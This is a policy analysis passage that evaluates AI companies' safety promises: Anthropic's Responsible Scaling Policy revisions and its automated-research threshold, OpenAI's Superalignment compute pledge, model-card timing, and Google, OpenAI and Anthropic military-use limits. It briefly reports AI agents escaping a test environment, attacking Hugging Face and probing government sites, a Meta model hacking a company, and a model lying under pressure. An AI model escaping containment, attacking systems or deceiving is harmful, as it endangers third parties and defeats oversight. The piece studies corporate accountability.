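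His 2016 email complicates that reading. Years before OpenAI had anything to sell, he gave a safety argument for becoming less open, so he probably didn't invent it to protect revenue. He may have believed both the safety argument and the commercial one. Someone who thinks the safest outcome is for a careful company to stay ahead would also see keeping secrets from rivals as a safety measure, so the two explanations predict the same conduct for as long as that company leads.

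Safety concerns and commercial interests can favor different decisions about openness when a company falls behind. Altman's remark about the wrong side of history came eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, and no new evidence that open weights were safe had appeared in that time. Meta's return to openness also followed pressure from Chinese developers. Fortune (2026) quotes Zuckerberg's aim that American open models should be "the best globally", and Reuters reported his call for lower barriers so that they could compete. His essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). If worrying capabilities had made Meta cautious in 2025, such an incident should have made it more cautious.

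Safety still had some effect on how these companies opened their models. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to imitate what an attacker would do with the weights. OpenAI released the model only after finding that this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Meta reported that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds in its own framework. Neither company had to withhold a model because of its tests, so outsiders can't tell how strictly either would follow its thresholds.

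On this record, a company's competitive position is a better guide than safety testing to whether it will open or close its models, though testing may affect when and how it releases them. A forecaster should expect a company that is behind to talk about openness and one that pulls ahead to become more careful. It would be strong evidence against this view if a company that trails its rivals had a model ready that would win back users, but withheld the weights because of a published test result. A market leader giving away its best model would also count against it. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in November 2019 comes closest to that second case, but OpenAI had no paying customers to lose.

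## Promises to pause when models become dangerous

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It had published nine versions by July 2026 and removed the promise in the fifth. In November 2026, it announced that it had met one of the policy's thresholds for dangerous capability.

### How the 2023 promise worked

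Anthropic (2023) placed a model at ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example with biological weapons. "Catastrophic" meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model also reached ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs of self-replication.

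Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect the weights against theft. Before letting anyone use the model, it had to have outside experts try and fail to get dangerous help from it. The company wrote in bold type, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale ran ahead of its ability to follow the safety procedures. This commitment is a written rule, which is level 5 on the scale of wording.

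The rule only works if the company notices the danger before reaching it. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It promised to test after every fourfold increase, and to design the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger point just after one test and its effective compute grows fourfold before the next. It would still need 1.5 times as much (6/4) to become dangerous, which leaves the company time to stop.

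If a test triggered and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been set too cautiously. If it had, the company would write a better test and update the policy before continuing. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, staff would lock down the weights and executives would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

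Anthropic had two ways out of its commitment to pause. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body with no financial stake that can elect some of Anthropic's directors. The company could also loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. An ordinary competitor didn't fit that description. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, addressed to the British government, described the company's protocols as ones "we are unilaterally adopting" and the pause as perhaps their most notable aspect.

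### From version 2 to version 3.4

Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing could not support such a precise figure, and it raised the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that the second version also let Anthropic relax its promise in more situations. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a footnote on page 13 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. An ordinary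 competitor could now give Anthropic grounds to lower its safeguards, but the introduction still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A reader who missed the footnote would have recorded a much firmer promise than the company had made.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the general duty to pause. It split the old requirements into steps Anthropic plans to take whatever others do and recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following [...] unilaterally". The table compares the last version before that rewrite with version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from 8 July.

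| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Use equally strong interim measures; failing that, withdraw the model. Pause training of comparable or stronger models until security is in place | No general duty to pause, though Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" |
| Competitors | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic must delay if it has a clear lead, or until it matches rivals that all have strong safety measures |
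| Stronger future safeguards | Required at higher thresholds, but largely undefined | Recommended to the industry; Anthropic's own goals go in a public roadmap and are not "hard commitments" |
| Reports | Summaries of tests and safeguards at each deployment | A risk report every three to six months, covering some internal models and explaining why the company went ahead |
| Outside review | Roughly yearly check that the company followed its procedures | The same check, plus a full review of a risk report if models pass the AI research threshold and the public text omits important evidence, or if the LTBT asks |
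| Notice of changes | Before they take effect | On or before the day they take effect |

The two conditions about competitors leave a large gap. The first applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop a similarly capable model. The second applies only if every competitor at that level can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. In the most likely situation, at least one rival is close behind and at least one is careless, so Anthropic has no duty to delay. This is also when a delay would hurt it most.

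The later 3.x versions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April Anthropic added the sentence about strongly considering a pause. That sentence rules out almost nothing, because nobody outside the company could show that it had failed to consider one. The April version also gave the LTBT the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July the company narrowed access to the unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, but it also promised to disclose every redaction in the public text.

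### What the policy changed while it was in force

The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025 are the policy's clearest effect. Version 2 required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous if it could not show otherwise, and Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 that way. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check Claude's inputs and outputs and block help with chemical and biological weapons. It put the safeguards in place at what it called reasonable cost, without having to pause.

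Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the work on version 3.0 of the RSP, believes the company would not have made its models as hard to misuse without a policy like it. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate, and a written requirement gave them a common goal. He is less sure that the policy helped security, and worries that the focus on protecting model weights may have taken effort away from fixing more ordinary weaknesses. He has an interest in the policy looking useful, but his doubts about security make his account more believable.

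Anthropic also reported its own lapses on the page that lists changes to the policy. A 2024 review found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It responded by tracking compliance more closely and making the rules more flexible.

Other companies copied the idea. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that had one by early 2026. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on these frameworks.

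All of this shows that the policy could make Anthropic do expensive work. The safeguards were ready when the company needed them, so this evidence doesn't show whether it would have paused without them.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its test results were ambiguous. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the regulation Anthropic had hoped for had not come. Third, a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls its highest security standard "currently not possible".

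Anthropic concluded from this that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. That follows only if its rivals would keep developing their models and if Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces risk by more than its own models add. Both are plausible, but the company has an obvious interest in believing the second.

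A pause might also have effects outside Anthropic. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously, and might have moved others to act. Karnofsky thinks outsiders would probably treat a lone pause as a false alarm as long as the evidence of danger is ambiguous. The case for keeping the promise depends mostly on who is right, and nobody has evidence from a real pause of that kind.

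He also argues that the old rule distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had passed a high threshold could have meant stopping for years, so staff had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. Any promise has this flaw if whoever makes it also decides whether its condition has been met. The company could instead have addressed the flaw by giving that decision to somebody else.

Critics reply that Anthropic had invited people to rely on its promise to pause. One recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company in advance, and says they never described it as conditional on other companies doing the same. Others say people made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. But he notes that the company could always revise the policy, and he has seen few specific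 accounts of who promised what to whom.

The critics' case does not depend on those private conversations, because Anthropic itself had told a government that it was acting unilaterally, and its published policy used the word "commitment" throughout. Its position in 2025 is harder to defend. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. So at least one senior member of staff already wanted to drop the pause in May 2025, when Anthropic reissued the policy with the "public commitment" in its first paragraph. This doesn't prove that the leadership had decided anything, but a researcher choosing an employer that summer would still have wanted to know that he was pushing for the change.

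Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but became more positive after studying it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they saw three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exit clause, or drop it openly and offer something in return. They preferred the third. They also thought the company could have offered more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain level. They mainly objected that, under the new system, Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

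The best verdict is "openly revised before it was tested". Anthropic announced the change, explained it at length and made it more than eight months before declaring that it had met a threshold, so employees, investors and legislators had that time to respond.

This is a weaker case of open revision than it first appears, for two reasons. Anthropic published the new policy on the day it took effect, although it had promised in version 2.2 to update the public text before any change took effect. Only two weeks earlier, the company had also written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. The new policy dropped this requirement, though Anthropic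 had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 that covered some of the same material.

We would expect a speaker in the position Kydland and Prescott described to drop a promise once it starts to look burdensome. Anthropic had already gained recruits and goodwill from the pause clause, and by 2026 its leaders thought they were reasonably likely to reach the highest thresholds within two years. A forecaster should therefore give little weight to any company's promise to pause unilaterally, even if the company means it.

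### Other companies' clauses and calls to slow down

Google DeepMind and OpenAI had added exceptions based on competitors' behavior well before Anthropic's rewrite. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, included pausing development or deployment if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Meta committed in February 2025 to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that the company could not reduce.

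Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's update as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Some of that weakening came before the update, so Anthropic can't have caused all of it. By July 2026 the *AI Safety Index* was faulting four companies for weakening their pledges to pause.

OpenAI halted the training of an advanced model in August 2026. A halt is better evidence than a written promise to pause, but how much better depends on what stopped, for how long and who decided. Engineers often stop a training run to repair it, and the company loses little by doing so. If executives stopped for months because of a test result while a rival kept training, they would have accepted the disadvantage that a promise to pause commits them to. The halt would still count as a kept promise only if the company's framework had required it. Otherwise it should be recorded as voluntary caution,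 which may reveal more about the people in charge than compliance would.

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the first concern he named was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Like the revised RSP, his call treats slowing down as something companies should do together. But it was a recommendation to others, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to anything if they refuse. Anyone who coded it as a promise to slow down would end up recording a reversal that never happened.

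### Anthropic meets its own threshold

Two months later, Anthropic's own technology reached the condition that Amodei had warned about. Under version 3.4, the company considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the company can "observe or expect" AI capabilities to progress at twice the earlier rate, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

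In Anthropic's example of "twice the rate", computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, two years of progress happen in one, and effective compute grows 81-fold ($9 \times 9$). Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not be enough to achieve this, because twice the input doesn't necessarily give twice the progress.

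In May, METR (2026), an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI speeds them up. METR introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, so it has a stake in their success.

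The August risk report was the next test. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said that an overall speed-up of more than 2 seemed "plausible". METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97.

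In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by then, and that the August report had understated the acceleration.

The public sentence, "Not yet by a factor of 2", was true of the central estimate but misleading. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own estimate of the speed-up as of October, published the same day, was about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. If August's central estimate of 1.97 was equally uncertain, there was about a 48% chance that the true figure was above 2. The sentence presented that nearly even chance as a no. By the tests for recording statements, it is a description and not a promise,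 so the fault lies in its accuracy. That matters here because Anthropic had offered candid risk reports partly in exchange for the pause.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared the recent rate of improvement on well-specified tasks with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems twice as quickly as a year ago, but omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks. The restriction matters because the RSP's threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole.

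Readers can't check much of the estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said this evidence could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason for secrecy. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on what it removed. But outsiders still have to rely on METR's judgement for the most important part of Anthropic's new system of transparency.

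Anthropic's position changed within about a week. At the start of November, it stated in its S-1, the filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the report and the RSP together and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed it. On 10 November, the company said in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that it was not relying on its observations of current models.

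The announcement did not oblige Anthropic to pause. The company would have to delay if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon reach the same point, but Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has described similar acceleration. The other trigger for a delay requires every competitor with such a model to have strong safety measures. The threshold does set goals for Anthropic itself, including ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work and systematic checks of Claude's behaviour. The company had already reported in April that it had launched the security projects. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop the best-resourced attackers, but does not promise to meet that standard alone.

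In version 2.2, the nearest equivalent threshold covered models able to cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Before training or deploying such a model, Anthropic would have needed at least enough security to protect its weights from state-level thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach that standard in time without stopping development or doing something nearly as drastic. If the old rule had still applied, Anthropic would probably have had to choose between a long pause and the exit clause in the footnote. The comparison isn't exact, because the old threshold depended on what a model could do, while the November announcement was based on what the company expected.

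Outside review is now the promise to watch. Now that the threshold has been met, Anthropic must submit any risk report on such models to at least one independent reviewer if the public version omits evidence a safety researcher would need. It must ask the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, but the LTBT must approve the choice. METR's two reviews suggest that this can work, because both were public and contradicted Anthropic on important points. The next risk report is due by February 2027, and until then the verdict on this promise is "not yet tested".

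## Promises about safety staff, disclosure and military use

A promise to pause may never be tested. Companies also promise to fund safety research, publish a safety report with each new model and refuse certain military work. Most of these promises are tested within months, so there are more outcomes to judge.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. The post ended by asking researchers to apply for jobs, so OpenAI was inviting people to rely on the figure, which makes the pledge a level 4 statement, a promise.

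The team lasted ten months. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders set the team's budget every quarter and routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1–2%.

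Even the team couldn't work out how much compute OpenAI had promised it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%, and gave three possible readings. The table compares these readings with the New Yorker figure, assuming that figure is a share of the July 2023 compute.

| Reading of the pledge | Due in the first year | What 1–2% would amount to |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 20% | 5–10% of what was due |
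| 5% in each of four years | 5% | 20–40% of what was due |
| 1–2% a year for three years, the bulk in the fourth | 1–2% | All of it |

On the loosest reading, OpenAI was on schedule when it closed the team.

To check the pledge, an outsider would have needed to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much went to alignment research each year, and which projects counted. OpenAI published no such accounts. It had also pledged the compute to the alignment problem, not to the team alone, and wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could count safety work anywhere in the company toward the pledge.

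OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Leike complained publicly that his team had struggled to get compute. In response, Altman and Brockman thanked him and described an approach that relied more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones, but they did not say what had happened to the 20% of compute.

Kahn's sources disagree about when the team began having trouble getting compute. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start, in which case OpenAI never put the pledge into practice. Either way, once Sutskever had gone, nobody on the team had enough standing in the company to get the team its share.

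"Silently lapsed" fits the tests better than "broken" for now, though many people would call this promise broken. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI has never announced that it dropped the figure. The verdict should change to "broken" in July 2027 unless OpenAI shows that alignment research received the promised amount. Catching up would take a small share of OpenAI's current compute. If OpenAI now has 20 times the compute it had in 2023, then 20% of the old amount is 1% of the new.

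### The safety teams that came after

OpenAI moved the roughly 25 people on the Superalignment team into other research groups. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company's restructuring, lists three more teams that it says OpenAI has since dissolved: AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. The page needs checking before anyone codes from it, because its summary counts all four closures as following the October 2025 restructuring, but two happened in 2024. It also places the end of Preparedness just before OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, while the Financial Times placed the team's end after the attack, at the end of that month.

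It is disputed whether OpenAI closed its Preparedness team, which assessed the company's models for catastrophic risks. After *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the Financial Times report, OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The two sides agree on most of the facts. Senior staff in separate teams now handle biological risk and cybersecurity, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that her predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July as the company merged safety with research.

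The 2023 pledge promised compute for work on a problem and did not commit the company to keeping a particular team, so closing a team did not in itself break it. But the reorganisations make any future pledge on resources harder to check, because when safety staff sit inside larger research groups, even a company acting in good faith would struggle to work out what share of the budget they use.

### Safety reports and their dates

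In the White House commitments of July 2023, companies promised to publish a safety report for each significant new model, but they set no deadline. They often publish the report on the day of release, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI did with GPT-5 that August.

Google did not do so with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days, but did not publish a model card (its name for such a report) until 16 April. Google said the release was "experimental" and that documentation would come when the model was generally available. Critics also said the six-page card gave little detail about tests for dangerous capabilities.

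The best verdict is "kept late", assuming a report about a release is due at the release. Google can fairly reply that it never agreed to a date. Calling the model experimental is a weaker defence, because members of the public were already using it and had no report for 22 days.

A missing report does not always break the promise. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a report, saying that it was not a frontier model. That is a reasonable defence, because the White House commitments are limited in scope.

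The later disputes concern rules that companies wrote for themselves. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes several that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has tracked. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework requires new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the group that the evaluations of the older model applied, then that Google had done additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

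If she is right, Google's first answer was misleading. But the rule as she quotes it requires Google only to evaluate, not to publish. The verdict depends on whether Google ran the additional tests before 12 February, which only Google knows.

xAI's rule is much easier to check. In August 2025 it published a threshold based on MASK, a test of how often a model lies under pressure, and ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Unless xAI had written that exception into the rule beforehand, the verdict is "broken".

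OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, also from February 2026, is a harder case. OpenAI rated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and Gallagher says its framework then called for safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. On page 29 of the safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous, but two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, replied that the wording was clear. OpenAI kept its promise to publish, and the report gave critics evidence that it may have broken its promise on safeguards. A coder should record the two promises separately, so that the company gets credit for the disclosure.

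### Exit agreements and incident reports

Much of the evidence about broken promises comes from former employees. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign an agreement not to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose equity they had already earned. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous partly because they feared losing this equity.

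After Vox reported the terms, Altman wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known about the provision. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and promised to fix the paperwork. Within a week, OpenAI wrote to former employees releasing them from the ban on criticism, except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other. The promise to fix the agreements therefore counts as "kept". Altman's claim that he had not known describes the past, so it needs a separate check. Vox soon published company documents containing such terms and his signature.

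In 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it emerged that OpenAI's models had also reached Australian government websites and tried to break into one run by the US Department of Education. On 16 September, OpenAI reported further incidents and set out a process for disclosing them. Early in October, Altman told a Politico podcast, "We are in the process of disclosing more incidents" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). He said he knew of none as severe as those already public.

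This is a stated plan (level 3) without a number or a date. Altman explained that some incidents involve security flaws, so OpenAI gives the affected organisations time to fix them and often lets them decide when to go public. The policy is sensible, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is holding an incident back for a good reason or has decided to keep it quiet. The *OpenAI Report Card*, from around the end of October, mentions the September reports and no later batch, but the page is hostile, so the omission is weak evidence that there wasn't one. The verdict is "not yet tested". OpenAI could make the plan checkable without exposing anyone by publishing how many incidents it is holding back and the date by which it will describe each one.

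Confidentiality still limits what insiders can reveal. Three safety researchers reportedly left OpenAI after sharing confidential information with an outside evaluator. Altman declined to comment on the researchers, but said the company still believes in working with outside testers and expects confidentiality. Former employees can now criticise OpenAI, but may still be unable to share the figures that would prove them right.

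### How Google and OpenAI dropped their military limits

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. This was a written rule (level 5), but it was narrower than many people remember, because Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas.

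The rule had some effect. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required certifications, so even without the principles it might not have won the whole contract.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the new principles in a blog post, citing global competition for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead. They did not say explicitly that the weapons pledge had been dropped, and readers found out from journalists who compared the two versions. Without evidence that Google built a weapon while the rule was in force, the verdict is "silently lapsed". In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Gemini as the first model, a use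 the old list might well have allowed.

OpenAI changed its usage policy more quietly. The policy had banned "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when the company rewrote the page without those words and described the new version as clearer. The Intercept noticed the omission two days later. OpenAI then said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools it was developing with a Pentagon research agency. The new policy still banned using its service to develop weapons.

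In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defending against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Both deals would have been hard to reconcile with the usage policy's old wording, but that wording was no longer in force. The verdict is again "silently lapsed". A usage policy is also a poor source of promises, because it tells customers what they may do with a product and the company can exempt anyone it likes.

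### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract, signed in July 2025. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of Claude, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

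Amodei refused the Pentagon's request a day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its safeguards. He said that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request."

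Anthropic's limit on mass domestic surveillance is firmer than its limit on fully autonomous weapons. Amodei called such surveillance incompatible with democratic values. His main objection to the weapons was that today's AI is not reliable enough, and he wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". If Anthropic supplies them after better tests, it could claim to be consistent with that statement. Both limits are also narrow. In June Amodei said he did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use would not have violated either limit.

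The Pentagon held that the limits were unnecessary. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who would decide Claude's uses than about the uses themselves. That difference still matters, because "lawful" use might include much of what Anthropic wanted to exclude. Amodei pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant.

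On 27 February Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic answered that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. Anthropic received the formal supply chain risk designation on 4 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), and it was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei promised on 5 March to challenge it in court, and Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. OpenAI meanwhile reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

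Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that there were two lawsuits because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. The courts have disagreed.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Early order | March: blocked the measures during the case | April: refused to suspend the designation |
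| Decision | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: upheld, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government retaliated against protected speech | The Pentagon had ample support for finding a security risk |
| Next step | The government was expected to contest the ruling | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, also called Hegseth's action "arbitrary and capricious", according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). In its request to the appeals court, Anthropic argues that the September decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026)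 predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour.

In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was about to move its classified AI work to other suppliers. By early October, before the courts had finished, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Even if a court victory cleared Anthropic's name, the company might not regain the Pentagon as a customer.

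The verdict on both limits is "kept so far", and the financial cost is partly known. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue in the spring at nearly $20 billion a year, so the $200 million contract was worth about 1% of annual revenue. The indirect losses could have been much larger. *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions* lists a paused $15 million deal and two financial firms that held back $80 million between them, with hundreds of millions of dollars at risk in 2026. Those figures come from Anthropic, which was trying to prove it had suffered harm. Its revenue kept growing, so its worst fears did not come true, but Amodei could not have known that in February.

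### Deadlines, observers and costs

Another kept promise is useful for comparison. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that its non-profit foundation would, within a year, add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks early. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, but the promise still counts as kept.

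| Promise | Deadline | Who could check | Cost of keeping it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: separate director | October 2026 | Attorney general | Low | Kept |
| OpenAI: fix exit agreements | None | Former employees | Low | Kept |
| Anthropic: two military limits | 27 February 2026, set by the Pentagon | The Pentagon | High | Kept so far |
| Google: report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | None stated | Anyone | Low | Kept late |
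| OpenAI: 20% of compute | July 2027 | Nobody outside | High | Silently lapsed |
| Google: no weapons | None | Few outsiders | Rising | Silently lapsed |
| OpenAI: no military use | None | Few outsiders | Rising | Silently lapsed |
| xAI: limit on lying | Each release | Anyone | A delayed product | Broken |

These are well-known cases, so they can't show how often companies keep such promises. They suggest that a deadline helps people judge a promise more than it makes a company keep it. xAI's rule applied at a definite moment, and xAI released the model anyway. It had also published its full safety framework six months after its own deadline.

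Outside observers seem to matter more when they can act on a broken promise. Anyone could compare xAI's score with its threshold, but nobody could stop the release or fine the company. The attorney general had a signed agreement to enforce, and OpenAI's former employees could take their own paperwork to the press. The promises that lapsed were not owed to anyone with that kind of power. Google did not owe its weapons rule to any customer, and the Superalignment team had to ask for its compute from the executives who were refusing it.

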